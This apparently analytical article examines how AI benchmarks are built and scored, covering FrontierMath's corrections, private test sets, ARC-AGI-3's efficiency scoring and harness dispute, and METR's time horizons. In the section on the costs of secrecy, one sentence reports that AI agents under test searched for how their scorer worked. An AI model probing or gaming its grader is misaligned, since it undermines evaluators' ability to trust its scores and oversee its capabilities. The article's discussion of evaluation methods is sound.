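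In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). When the original Tier 4 launched, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

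The old and new scores differ by over 92 points, but they come from different versions of the test because the problems changed. The corrections can't account for most of the difference. Suppose 42% of the old Tier 4 problems had wrong official answers, so that no model could get credit for solving them. A model that scored 5% on the whole set would then have solved about 9% of the sound problems ($0.05/0.58 \approx 0.09$), still far below 97.6%.

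OpenAI's access to the solutions can't explain it either. Astra missed only about one problem. If Epoch AI made the corrected set by repairing old problems and removing seven, at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems are still in it, and Astra must have solved nearly all of them. Some doubt remains because earlier tests of OpenAI's models had already sent the held-out questions to OpenAI's servers, which made them semi-private in ARC Prize's terms.

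### A ranking that moved to private tests

Artificial Analysis is a company that tests commercial models and combines the results in its Intelligence Index. On 4 September 2026, it announced version 4.2, which doubled the share of held-out material in the index to 40% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That 40% consisted of long office projects (AA-Briefcase, 15%), a test of factual knowledge (AA-Omniscience, 15%) and physics problems whose solutions are secret (CritPt, 10%). Within days, the company announced version 4.3, which added a business-software test with a private set.

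Version 5 came out in late October. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, put the share of private tests and hidden answers at 60%. The weights that Artificial Analysis publishes in its methodology add up to the same figure:

| Test | Material | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% |
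| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 15% |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Physics research problems, with secret solutions | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks across several business programs | 5% |
| Total | | 60% |

A notice on Artificial Analysis' website, next to *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), says that private datasets make up the majority of its index for the first time. This is true only if CritPt counts as private, because the share is exactly half without it. The company's catalogue of tests, *AI Model Evaluations*, labels the other four datasets "Private Dataset" but does not give CritPt that label.

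These tests are also semi-private by ARC Prize's definition, since Artificial Analysis runs commercial models through APIs. Fable 5.1, which led version 4.2, is on Anthropic's list of models with 30-day retention, so Anthropic would have kept the AA-Briefcase tasks for a month unless the two companies had agreed otherwise. Artificial Analysis also uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to mark the answers. It sends each of these models the task and the criterion to apply, so companies with models in the test may also receive parts of the marking scheme.

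The order of the top models changed between versions. Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra in version 4.2, but in a table of version 5 scores that Google DeepMind published, Astra has 57 and Fable 5.1 has 49. The top two models in that table, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 59 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 with 58, are newer, so their ranks don't show how the switch to private tests affected older models.

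A change in the mix of tests can reverse a ranking by itself, so the reversal doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 had been relying on public questions. Suppose model A scores 80% on coding and 50% on office work, while model B scores 60% and 70%. If coding counts for 60% of the index and office work for the rest, A leads by 68 to 64. If coding counts for 40%, B leads by 66 to 62, even though neither model has changed or seen a question in advance. Version 5 changed the weights, replaced several tests and made others harder, so we can't tell from the ranking alone how much secrecy contributed.

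The results for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, have the same problem. In version 4.3 the best of them was 3 points behind the leader, according to IT之家, and in version 5 the gap was 12 points. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released its parameters. The best model that people could already download was 26 points behind. The article attributes the wider gap to the private questions, which it says removed the inflation in scores that came from developers optimising for public ones.

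Its own figures for individual tests don't fit that explanation well. The two most striking gaps are on public tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 63% for Astra. On the private FrontierCode 2.0, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. This comparison doesn't show that developers trained for the old public tests, though some may well have. A fair check would split one test at random into public and private halves, run every model on both, and look for unusually large drops on the private half.

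### Practising for a secret test

Even if a test's questions stay perfectly secret, a company can still train its model on other questions of the same kind. Keeping the kind of task secret as well would prevent this, but only until the first model takes the test.

Results on Witness, a private benchmark Guanghan Ning built from interactive puzzle games, hint at the effect. Opus 5 had made a large gain on ARC-AGI-3, which also uses unfamiliar games. On Witness, The Decoder reported, it improved much less over Opus 4.8 and was statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8.

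Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though Witness can't show what Anthropic trained on. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning. Two puzzles are too few to decide between these explanations, but the comparison shows why a second private test from a different author is useful, since training for one author's style may not help with the other's.

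### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes. FrontierMath had been in use for about a year and a half before the correction, and very few people could have noticed a faulty problem. The faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified also survived for about 18 months, even though that test is public, but anyone who doubted a score could open the task and check. Grading can go wrong too. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis regraded every model on CritPt v2 after the test's makers improved the grading, and readers couldn't independently check how far off the earlier scores were.

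Secret sets also tend to be small, because each question needs an expert author and leaks make some of that work useless. A score of 50% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points on 120 tasks, and 11 points on the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4. Running the models can also be expensive. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that testing one model on 55 semi-private games cost over $10,000. The foundation changed its standard instructions afterwards but did not retest the six earlier models, which it estimated would cost $40,000, so scores from before and after the change are not quite comparable.

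Repeated testing gradually makes a test less secret. Each run sends the questions to a server again, and a developer learns something from each score even if the server deletes everything. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 120 tasks, and each version would score 50% in the long run. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 8.5 points too high on average, by chance. Versions of one model usually fail on many of the same tasks, so the real effect is smaller, but it grows with the number of attempts.

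The 2025 ARC Prize contest dealt with this by using two sets of tasks. During the contest, the public standings showed scores on the semi-private set, which entrants could use to improve their programs. The final ranking came from the private set, so luck on the semi-private tasks would not carry over to it. Entrants had to share their solutions before they saw their private score.

Testers now have to protect their answer keys from the models as well as from the companies, because in July 2026 AI agents under test searched for information about how their scorer worked.

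### Letting outsiders check

The simplest way to let outsiders examine a secret test is to publish sample questions. The programmer Ciro Santilli argues on his website that open test sets would be best if everyone tested models trained only on text older than the test, but that companies don't disclose enough about their training for this to work. He therefore favours ARC Prize's approach of publishing a large set of questions that is as hard as the private set. Outsiders can then study the public questions and reproduce results on them.

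Samples also let readers watch a model at work. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays and reasoning traces and links to recordings of the public games. However, the official scores came from the semi-private games, so readers have to trust that those games are similar to the public ones.

An outside auditor can reduce the need for trust. ARC Prize has an academic panel that validates its testing method while the questions stay hidden. Auditors could also check the questions, and a small sample would be enough. If 42% of the problems in a large collection have errors, a random sample of ten will include at least one faulty problem 99.6% of the time ($1 - 0.58^{10}$). The auditor still has to recognise the error, which is much harder for research mathematics than for coloured grids. ARC Prize could ask members of the public to try the grid tasks in ARC-AGI-2,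 and it kept only those that at least two people had solved.

Testers can also publish a secret set once they stop using it. Outsiders can then find the errors, recalculate old scores and see whether the samples were representative. The check comes too late for anyone who relied on the scores at the time, and the testers have to pay for a replacement. They lose little, though, by publishing a set that is already saturated, such as FrontierMath's Tier 4.

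## Measuring how fast a system learns something new

To measure how quickly a system learns, researchers give it an unfamiliar task and track how fast it improves. A high score on a secret test doesn't show how much practice the system needed to get it.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues for measuring learning because developers can give a program almost any level of skill at a particular task, either by building in their own knowledge or by giving it more training data. A program that beats the world chess champion may owe its skill to its programmers and a huge number of practice games, and it may be unable to learn draughts.

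He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skill. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks and ways of teaching them, his formula is roughly

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task. Generalization difficulty is how far the test situations go beyond the ones the system practised on. If the two sets are identical, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit. Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system had before it started, and experience is how much relevant information it took in while learning.

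Suppose systems A, B and C all reach the same skill on the same task. A starts with 1 unit of prior knowledge and needs 1 unit of experience. B also starts with 1 unit but needs 9 units of experience, so A's value is five times as high as B's. C starts with 9 units of knowledge and needs 1 unit of experience. It gets the same value as B, because it already had most of the solution. Counting only experience would give C the same value as A.

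Nobody can calculate these values exactly, because Chollet measures knowledge and difficulty by the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and no general method can find that length. Practical tests use unfamiliar tasks that require only knowledge nearly everyone has, and measure how much experience each system needs to solve them.

### Two learning curves

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of experience with a task. These invented curves show how often two models solve the first, second and later problems in a series of seven related ones:

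| Problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Model Y | 10% | 30% | 45% | 55% | 62% | 67% | 70% |

X starts 40 points ahead of Y and finishes 10 points ahead, but Y gains 60 points while X gains 30. Y looks like the better learner, although X would be more useful at every point in the table. The slope also depends on where we measure it. Y gains 20 points between the first two problems but only 3 between the last two, while X gains 5 each time.

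Comparing gains puts strong models at a disadvantage, because a model that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points. One remedy is to divide each gain by the largest gain possible. This gives 0.60 for X and 0.67 for Y, so most of Y's lead disappears.

A rising curve could also mean that the later problems were easier. Researchers can check this by shuffling the order, or by giving the model the seventh problem on its own. If the model does better on that problem after six related ones than it does alone, the earlier problems helped.

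The benchmark *EvaLearn* (2025) tests language models on 648 problems of six types, arranged into 182 sequences of related problems. A model works through each sequence in order so that it can use what it learned from earlier problems. Of the nine models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a middling start and improved strongly, while some others gained little or even did worse after seeing earlier problems. Models that were better at solving problems in isolation weren't consistently better at learning. All nine are now out of date, but their results show that in real systems too, a higher starting level doesn't always mean greater improvement.

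### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles of its earlier tests with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

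Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls. Later levels add new rules and combine them with old ones, so a player who has understood level 1 has an advantage in level 2.

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the designers tried to control prior knowledge. The games rely only on ideas that people pick up very early in life, for example that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real objects, and no conventions such as green for "go". The designers also wanted every game to be new. To check this, they treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

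Luck shouldn't help much either. ARC Prize allows random play to solve a level at most 1 time in 10,000. It is more lenient about opening levels, and random play wins the first level of one game about 1 time in 355.

The test counts experience in actions, which are moves that affect the game. Reasoning, running code and rereading earlier screens don't count, so a system can use fewer actions by thinking for a very long time before each one.

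### The human study

To get human scores for comparison, ARC Prize invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. The paper reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. Each person could try each game only once. Staff asked people to wrap up after 20 minutes, and half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes.

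Participants got $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. They therefore had no financial reason to use fewer actions, although some restarted a level they had solved to do it in fewer.

About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the test only if at least two of them finished every level. This is what the foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It doesn't mean that a typical person can. The foundation has released records of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and in 145 of them (42%) the player finished the game. All ten people who tried the game code-named r11l finished it, compared with 2 of the 14 who tried bp35.

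### Scoring a level by hand

ARC Prize calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level, it ranks the people who finished by how many actions they took, and uses the person in the middle as the human baseline. If two people share the middle, it uses the slower one. When the baseline is $h$ actions and the AI system takes $a$, the level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

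(The paper's own equation puts the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%. Its text gives 115%, and so does ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*.)

Suppose four people finish a level in 18, 22, 30 and 41 actions, and an AI system takes 40. The baseline is 30, so the system scores $(30/40)^2 \approx 56\%$.

Before a revision in April 2026, ARC Prize used the second-best person as the baseline, and the same system would have scored $(22/40)^2 \approx 30\%$. The foundation changed the baseline because the old one rewarded luck. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could prevent a player from finishing in the fewest possible actions. The foundation also raised the cap from 100% to 115%, so that players who beat the baseline on most levels can make up for one bad level. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

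Squaring the ratio penalizes blind search. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% instead of the 50% a simple ratio would give. ARC Prize had seen a small search program win a contest before the launch. The program learned which actions changed the picture and tried those. It finished 18 levels and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. In official tests of large models, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so a finished level scores at least 4% and an unfinished one scores nothing.

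Later levels count for more. With $n$ levels in the game and $k$ of them finished, the game score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l \cdot S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

In a six-level game the weights add up to 21. If the level in the example is the third, its 56% adds $0.56 \times 3/21$, or 8 points, to the game score. The first term inside the brackets also caps the game score, so a system that finishes five of the six levels can't score more than 15/21, or 71%, however few actions it takes. The total score is the average over all games.

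### The people who did not finish

The baseline for a level excludes everyone who failed to finish that level. Twelve people tried the public game sp80, and two of them completed its last level. The baseline for that level is the slower of their two results.

People who finish a hard level probably learn these games faster than people who don't, so 100% is well above what an average person would score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

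*momom2's shortform*, a forum post, compares ARC Prize's headline of "100% human-solvable, <1% AI solved" to p-hacking, which means choosing an analysis to get a striking result. The complaint about the 100% is fair, because that figure measures whether anyone can finish a game, while the AI figure measures how efficiently models play. Still, the gap at launch was very large. The average person might score well below 48% on the private games, which are harder than the public ones, but the best model scored 0.5%.

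### From 0.5% to 62.7%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. These scores and the other official ones below come from the 55 semi-private games.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1%. ARC Prize reviewed recordings of their games to find where learning failed. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished level 1 in 37 actions under the wrong assumption that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing objects, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

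Opus 4.7 scored 2.04% on that game. The game has seven levels, so the first counts for 1/28 of the score, or 3.6%. The model must have got about 57% on that level, which implies a human baseline of about 28 actions. Its fairly efficient win on level 1 therefore showed very little about whether it had understood the rules, and its failure on level 2 was much more informative.

In other games, the models identified what an action did but not its purpose. By its fourth move in cd82, Opus 4.7 had found that one key rotated a container, and two moves later it found that another poured or dipped paint. It never worked out that it should rotate the container and dip it to copy a target picture. GPT-5.5 mistook one unfamiliar game for Breakout, an old arcade game, and wasted its moves on that assumption.

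Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize announced that Opus 4.8 had reached 1.5% around the start of June, and GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% at High reasoning effort, the only setting ARC Prize had time to test. Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September with 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness. In a second harness, the Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort, with the cost of each run:

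| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Cost (Standard) | Cost (Adapter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

In the Standard harness, more reasoning generally helps a lot, but Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort. This may be because the harness deletes the model's private reasoning after every move but keeps its visible reply. A model with no private reasoning may think in the reply instead, and can then read those thoughts on later moves.

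In the Provider Adapter, all six scores are within about 3 points of each other. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which matches the run at max effort, and the published version gave 99.99%. Picking the best of six runs makes little difference here, though it can inflate a score.

### Fewer moves than people

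At max effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Leading models tend either to fail to work out a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person, so the final score depends mostly on how many levels a model finishes. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games the systems finished. momom2's complaint that the measure was close to a yes-or-no result seems about right for the strongest models.

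Astra's notes suggest that it saved moves by keeping track of each game in a shorthand it invented. It recorded where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" as part of a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms.

A system can use fewer moves because it plans better, even if it learns no faster. A player spends some moves finding out the rules and others carrying out a plan, and both count toward the score. If a person finds the rules in 10 moves and then takes 30 to reach the goal, a system that also needs 10 moves to find them could score much better by planning a 12-move route. ARC Prize has estimated the fewest moves that a player who already knew the rules would need. Subtracting that number from a player's total would give a rough measure of exploration, though it would also include moves wasted while carrying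 out the plan.

The comparison also leaves out money and time. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game ($18,817 for 55 games), while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. People worked under time pressure, while a model can reason at length before every move without losing points.

### The dispute over the harness

Five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI published its objections to the Standard harness. Its staff had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% even though it had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. When they looked at the model's games, they found two problems with its memory.

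First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. Sol could still see its past moves and its short notes about them, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. Second, the harness kept only the latest 175,000 characters of the conversation. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, about 42 screens fill that space, and the model then loses its earliest observations.

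OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, which OpenAI calls compaction, summarizes old material when the conversation gets too long. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

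OpenAI used these results to claim a lead over Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The results don't support that claim, because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from the harder semi-private ones.

In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, ARC Prize argued for a common interface because it wants to compare models under the same conditions and thinks that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need special help with each new kind of task. It also has evidence that help designed for some tasks doesn't carry over to others. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three games, then tried the harnesses on public games the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

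This is a good argument against harnesses that contain advice about particular games, but a weaker one against letting a model remember its own reasoning, which helps with almost any long task. The participants in the human study could remember why they had made their last move. Chollet accepted much of this distinction in his reply to OpenAI, The Decoder reported. He ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge about its format, but said that general settings available to any API customer are fair if the tester reports them along with the cost.

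The Provider Adapter uses the same two features, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because the adapter's features differ between providers. The adapter seems fairer for judging whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, since OpenAI didn't create those features for this test.

As The Next Web points out, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Sol has no matching score in the Provider Adapter. If the two settings helped Sol by the same factor as on the public games, it would have scored about 22%, so the settings can't explain most of Astra's lead.

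### Near-perfect scores with weaker models

Other developers have reported scores close to Astra's with older models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the team connected Opus 5 to its software kit for AI agents. The team's program saved every screen to a log, which Opus 5 could search and write code to analyse. The model wrote 734 scripts across 25 games and finished every level. The team also reports that Nvidia's harness scored 100% with the same model.

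Strands Agents compares its result with Opus 5's official 30.16%, but the 25 games it used appear to be the public set. ARC Prize warned about public-set scores from the start, and released a program that gets 100% on those games just by replaying human moves. A public score can mislead even when nobody cheats, because developers who can watch their system fail on a game tend to fix whatever went wrong there, and the fix may not help with other games.

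Academic groups face the same limit. *VISTA* (2026) tests a harness that works with images, and the harness in *Schema* (2026) has the model write a program describing how each game works. Both papers used the 25 public games, and ARC Prize doesn't release the others for general academic use. ARC Prize (2026) reported that one prizewinner in its 2026 contest found results on the public games to be a poor guide to the score on the hidden ones. To find out how well Opus 5 learns new games with these tools, someone would have to run the same harness on the semi-private set.

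Tools also change what the action count measures. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs to fight guards and predict where patrols would move. Another program checked Astra's predictions against what happened on the screen. A system like this can try thousands of moves in its own copy of the game, and none of them count as actions. The people in the human study had no code and no scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of a model and its tools.

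A model might also score low because it struggles to read coloured grids, even if it understands rules well. *DiG-bench* (2026) tried to separate the two abilities by testing text versions of five public games, with short strings in place of grids, and no longer found that people needed fewer steps than models. The evidence is thin because some of the rules were spatial and had no exact equivalent in text.

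ARC Prize doesn't think reading the grids is the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game in the same format with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model run code on earlier screens, which may have helped it read them. Scores from early 2026 may therefore understate how well models could learn rules. Astra's near-perfect score doesn't have this problem, because a system that couldn't read the grids wouldn't have finished the games.

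### Beyond a single game

Astra's results are strong evidence that it can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world within one session. It finished nearly all of 55 games without being told their goals, and random play would almost never have solved the later levels.

Astra's prior knowledge is harder to measure. ARC Prize believes that leading models had trained on large numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although its instructions didn't include the colour code. Developers could also generate thousands of unfamiliar-looking games for practice, and 25 of the real ones are public. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which limits the benefit of such practice but doesn't remove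 it. In terms of Chollet's formula, the test measures Astra's experience quite well, but Astra could still be like system C, which needed little experience because it already knew so much.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure whether learning lasts. A model's notes from one game don't carry over to the next, and playing doesn't change its parameters, so it would start even the same game from scratch the next day. A person who had played 50 of these games would probably approach the 51st differently from the first. To test whether a model improves with experience across games, researchers could let it keep its notes, give it the games in random order, and plot its action efficiency from the first game to the last.

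The games are also simpler than most situations in which people learn. ARC Prize acknowledges that their rules are fixed and their goals are closed-ended. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and players know that an attempt worked when a new level starts. A new employee trying to find out what a customer wants may get no such signal for months.

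## Long tasks with a checkable result

The games in ARC-AGI-3 take people only minutes, but a software project can take days, and an early mistake may not cause trouble until near the end. Researchers therefore also test models on long tasks. They mostly choose tasks whose result a program can check, such as code that has to pass hidden tests, because marking days of work by hand is slow and graders may disagree.

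### How errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result. It then completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$) and a 1,000-step task about 4 times in 100,000.

Now suppose the model notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves a lasting error, so the model completes 100 steps about 90% of the time and 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. Repairing most errors lets it handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. A short test would hardly reveal this ability, because error repair raises the success rate on a three-step problem only from 97.0% to 99.7%.

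In real tasks, some errors do no harm, but a model that misreads its instructions at the start can carry out every later step correctly and still produce something useless.

A long task in this sense must also have steps that depend on earlier ones. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems isn't a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each take one problem and finish in an hour. Debugging a complicated program is a better example, because each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

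### RE-Bench and the effect of more time

In 2024, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues published RE-Bench, an early comparison of people and AI agents that showed how much the time limit can matter. An agent is a model in a harness that lets it run commands and use tools over many steps. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making code for graphics chips run faster. Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at these problems.

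With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours could be split into separate attempts, with only the best one counting, so this wasn't a test of four days' continuous work. Still, the experts gained much more from extra time than the agents did.

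Those agents ran on 2024 models, so their scores are out of date, but they show how much the comparison with experts depended on the time limit. A researcher who tested only at two hours would have concluded that agents were far better than experts at this work, the opposite of what they would have concluded from testing only at 32 hours.

### From human times to a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that had also produced RE-Bench, then looked for a single scale for tasks lasting from a few seconds to many hours, and chose the time a skilled person needs to complete them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in that time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. This differs from how long the model itself works, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the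 tasks they complete.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Finding a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a script to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing financial trades takes eight hours. The 170 tasks include the seven from RE-Bench and 97 from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that run up to about 30 hours. METR keeps most of the tasks unpublished.

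METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs 2 hours and another 8, the task counts as a 4-hour task ($\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 4$).

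METR next runs the agent six times on each task. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls with each doubling of $t$. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

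Take a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and an illustrative slope of 0.6 per doubling. The chance of success reaches 80% when $0.6 \times d = \ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, where $d$ is the number of doublings below the 50% horizon. That gives $d \approx 2.31$, so the 80% horizon is $320 / 2^{2.31}$, or about 65 minutes. The same curve gives the chance of success at other lengths:

| Human time | 10 min | 65 min | 160 min | 320 min | 640 min |
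|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 95% | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% |

The fivefold gap between the two horizons is typical of what Kwa and colleagues found, but individual models can differ a lot from it. On METR's first set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is almost 11 times the 80% horizon, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.4.

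These gaps are wider than the step-by-step calculation predicts. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, a model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes would have an 80% horizon of about 103 minutes ($320 \times \ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$). In METR's data, it is about 65 minutes. Agents fail at some fairly short tasks and succeed at some very long ones, so length can't be the only thing that makes a task hard.

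METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% chance of success at a given length therefore partly reflects differences between tasks of that length.

Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. We would expect this from the calculation with repaired errors.

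### The horizons so far

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The first five rows below come from that release. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
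| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered some of the January values. By October its data file listed Opus 4.5 at 294 minutes (about 4.9 hours), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The correction is small compared with the interval.

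The doubling time is how long it takes for the best models' horizon to double. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The January release gave the same figure for the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the originals, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

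The most recent update is from 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report a doubling time of 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended and require judgment.

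If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if they double every seven months. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between the 131-day and 89-day doubling times in the January release. The new figure is therefore consistent with the fast growth METR had already measured, and doesn't by itself show that progress sped up during 2026.

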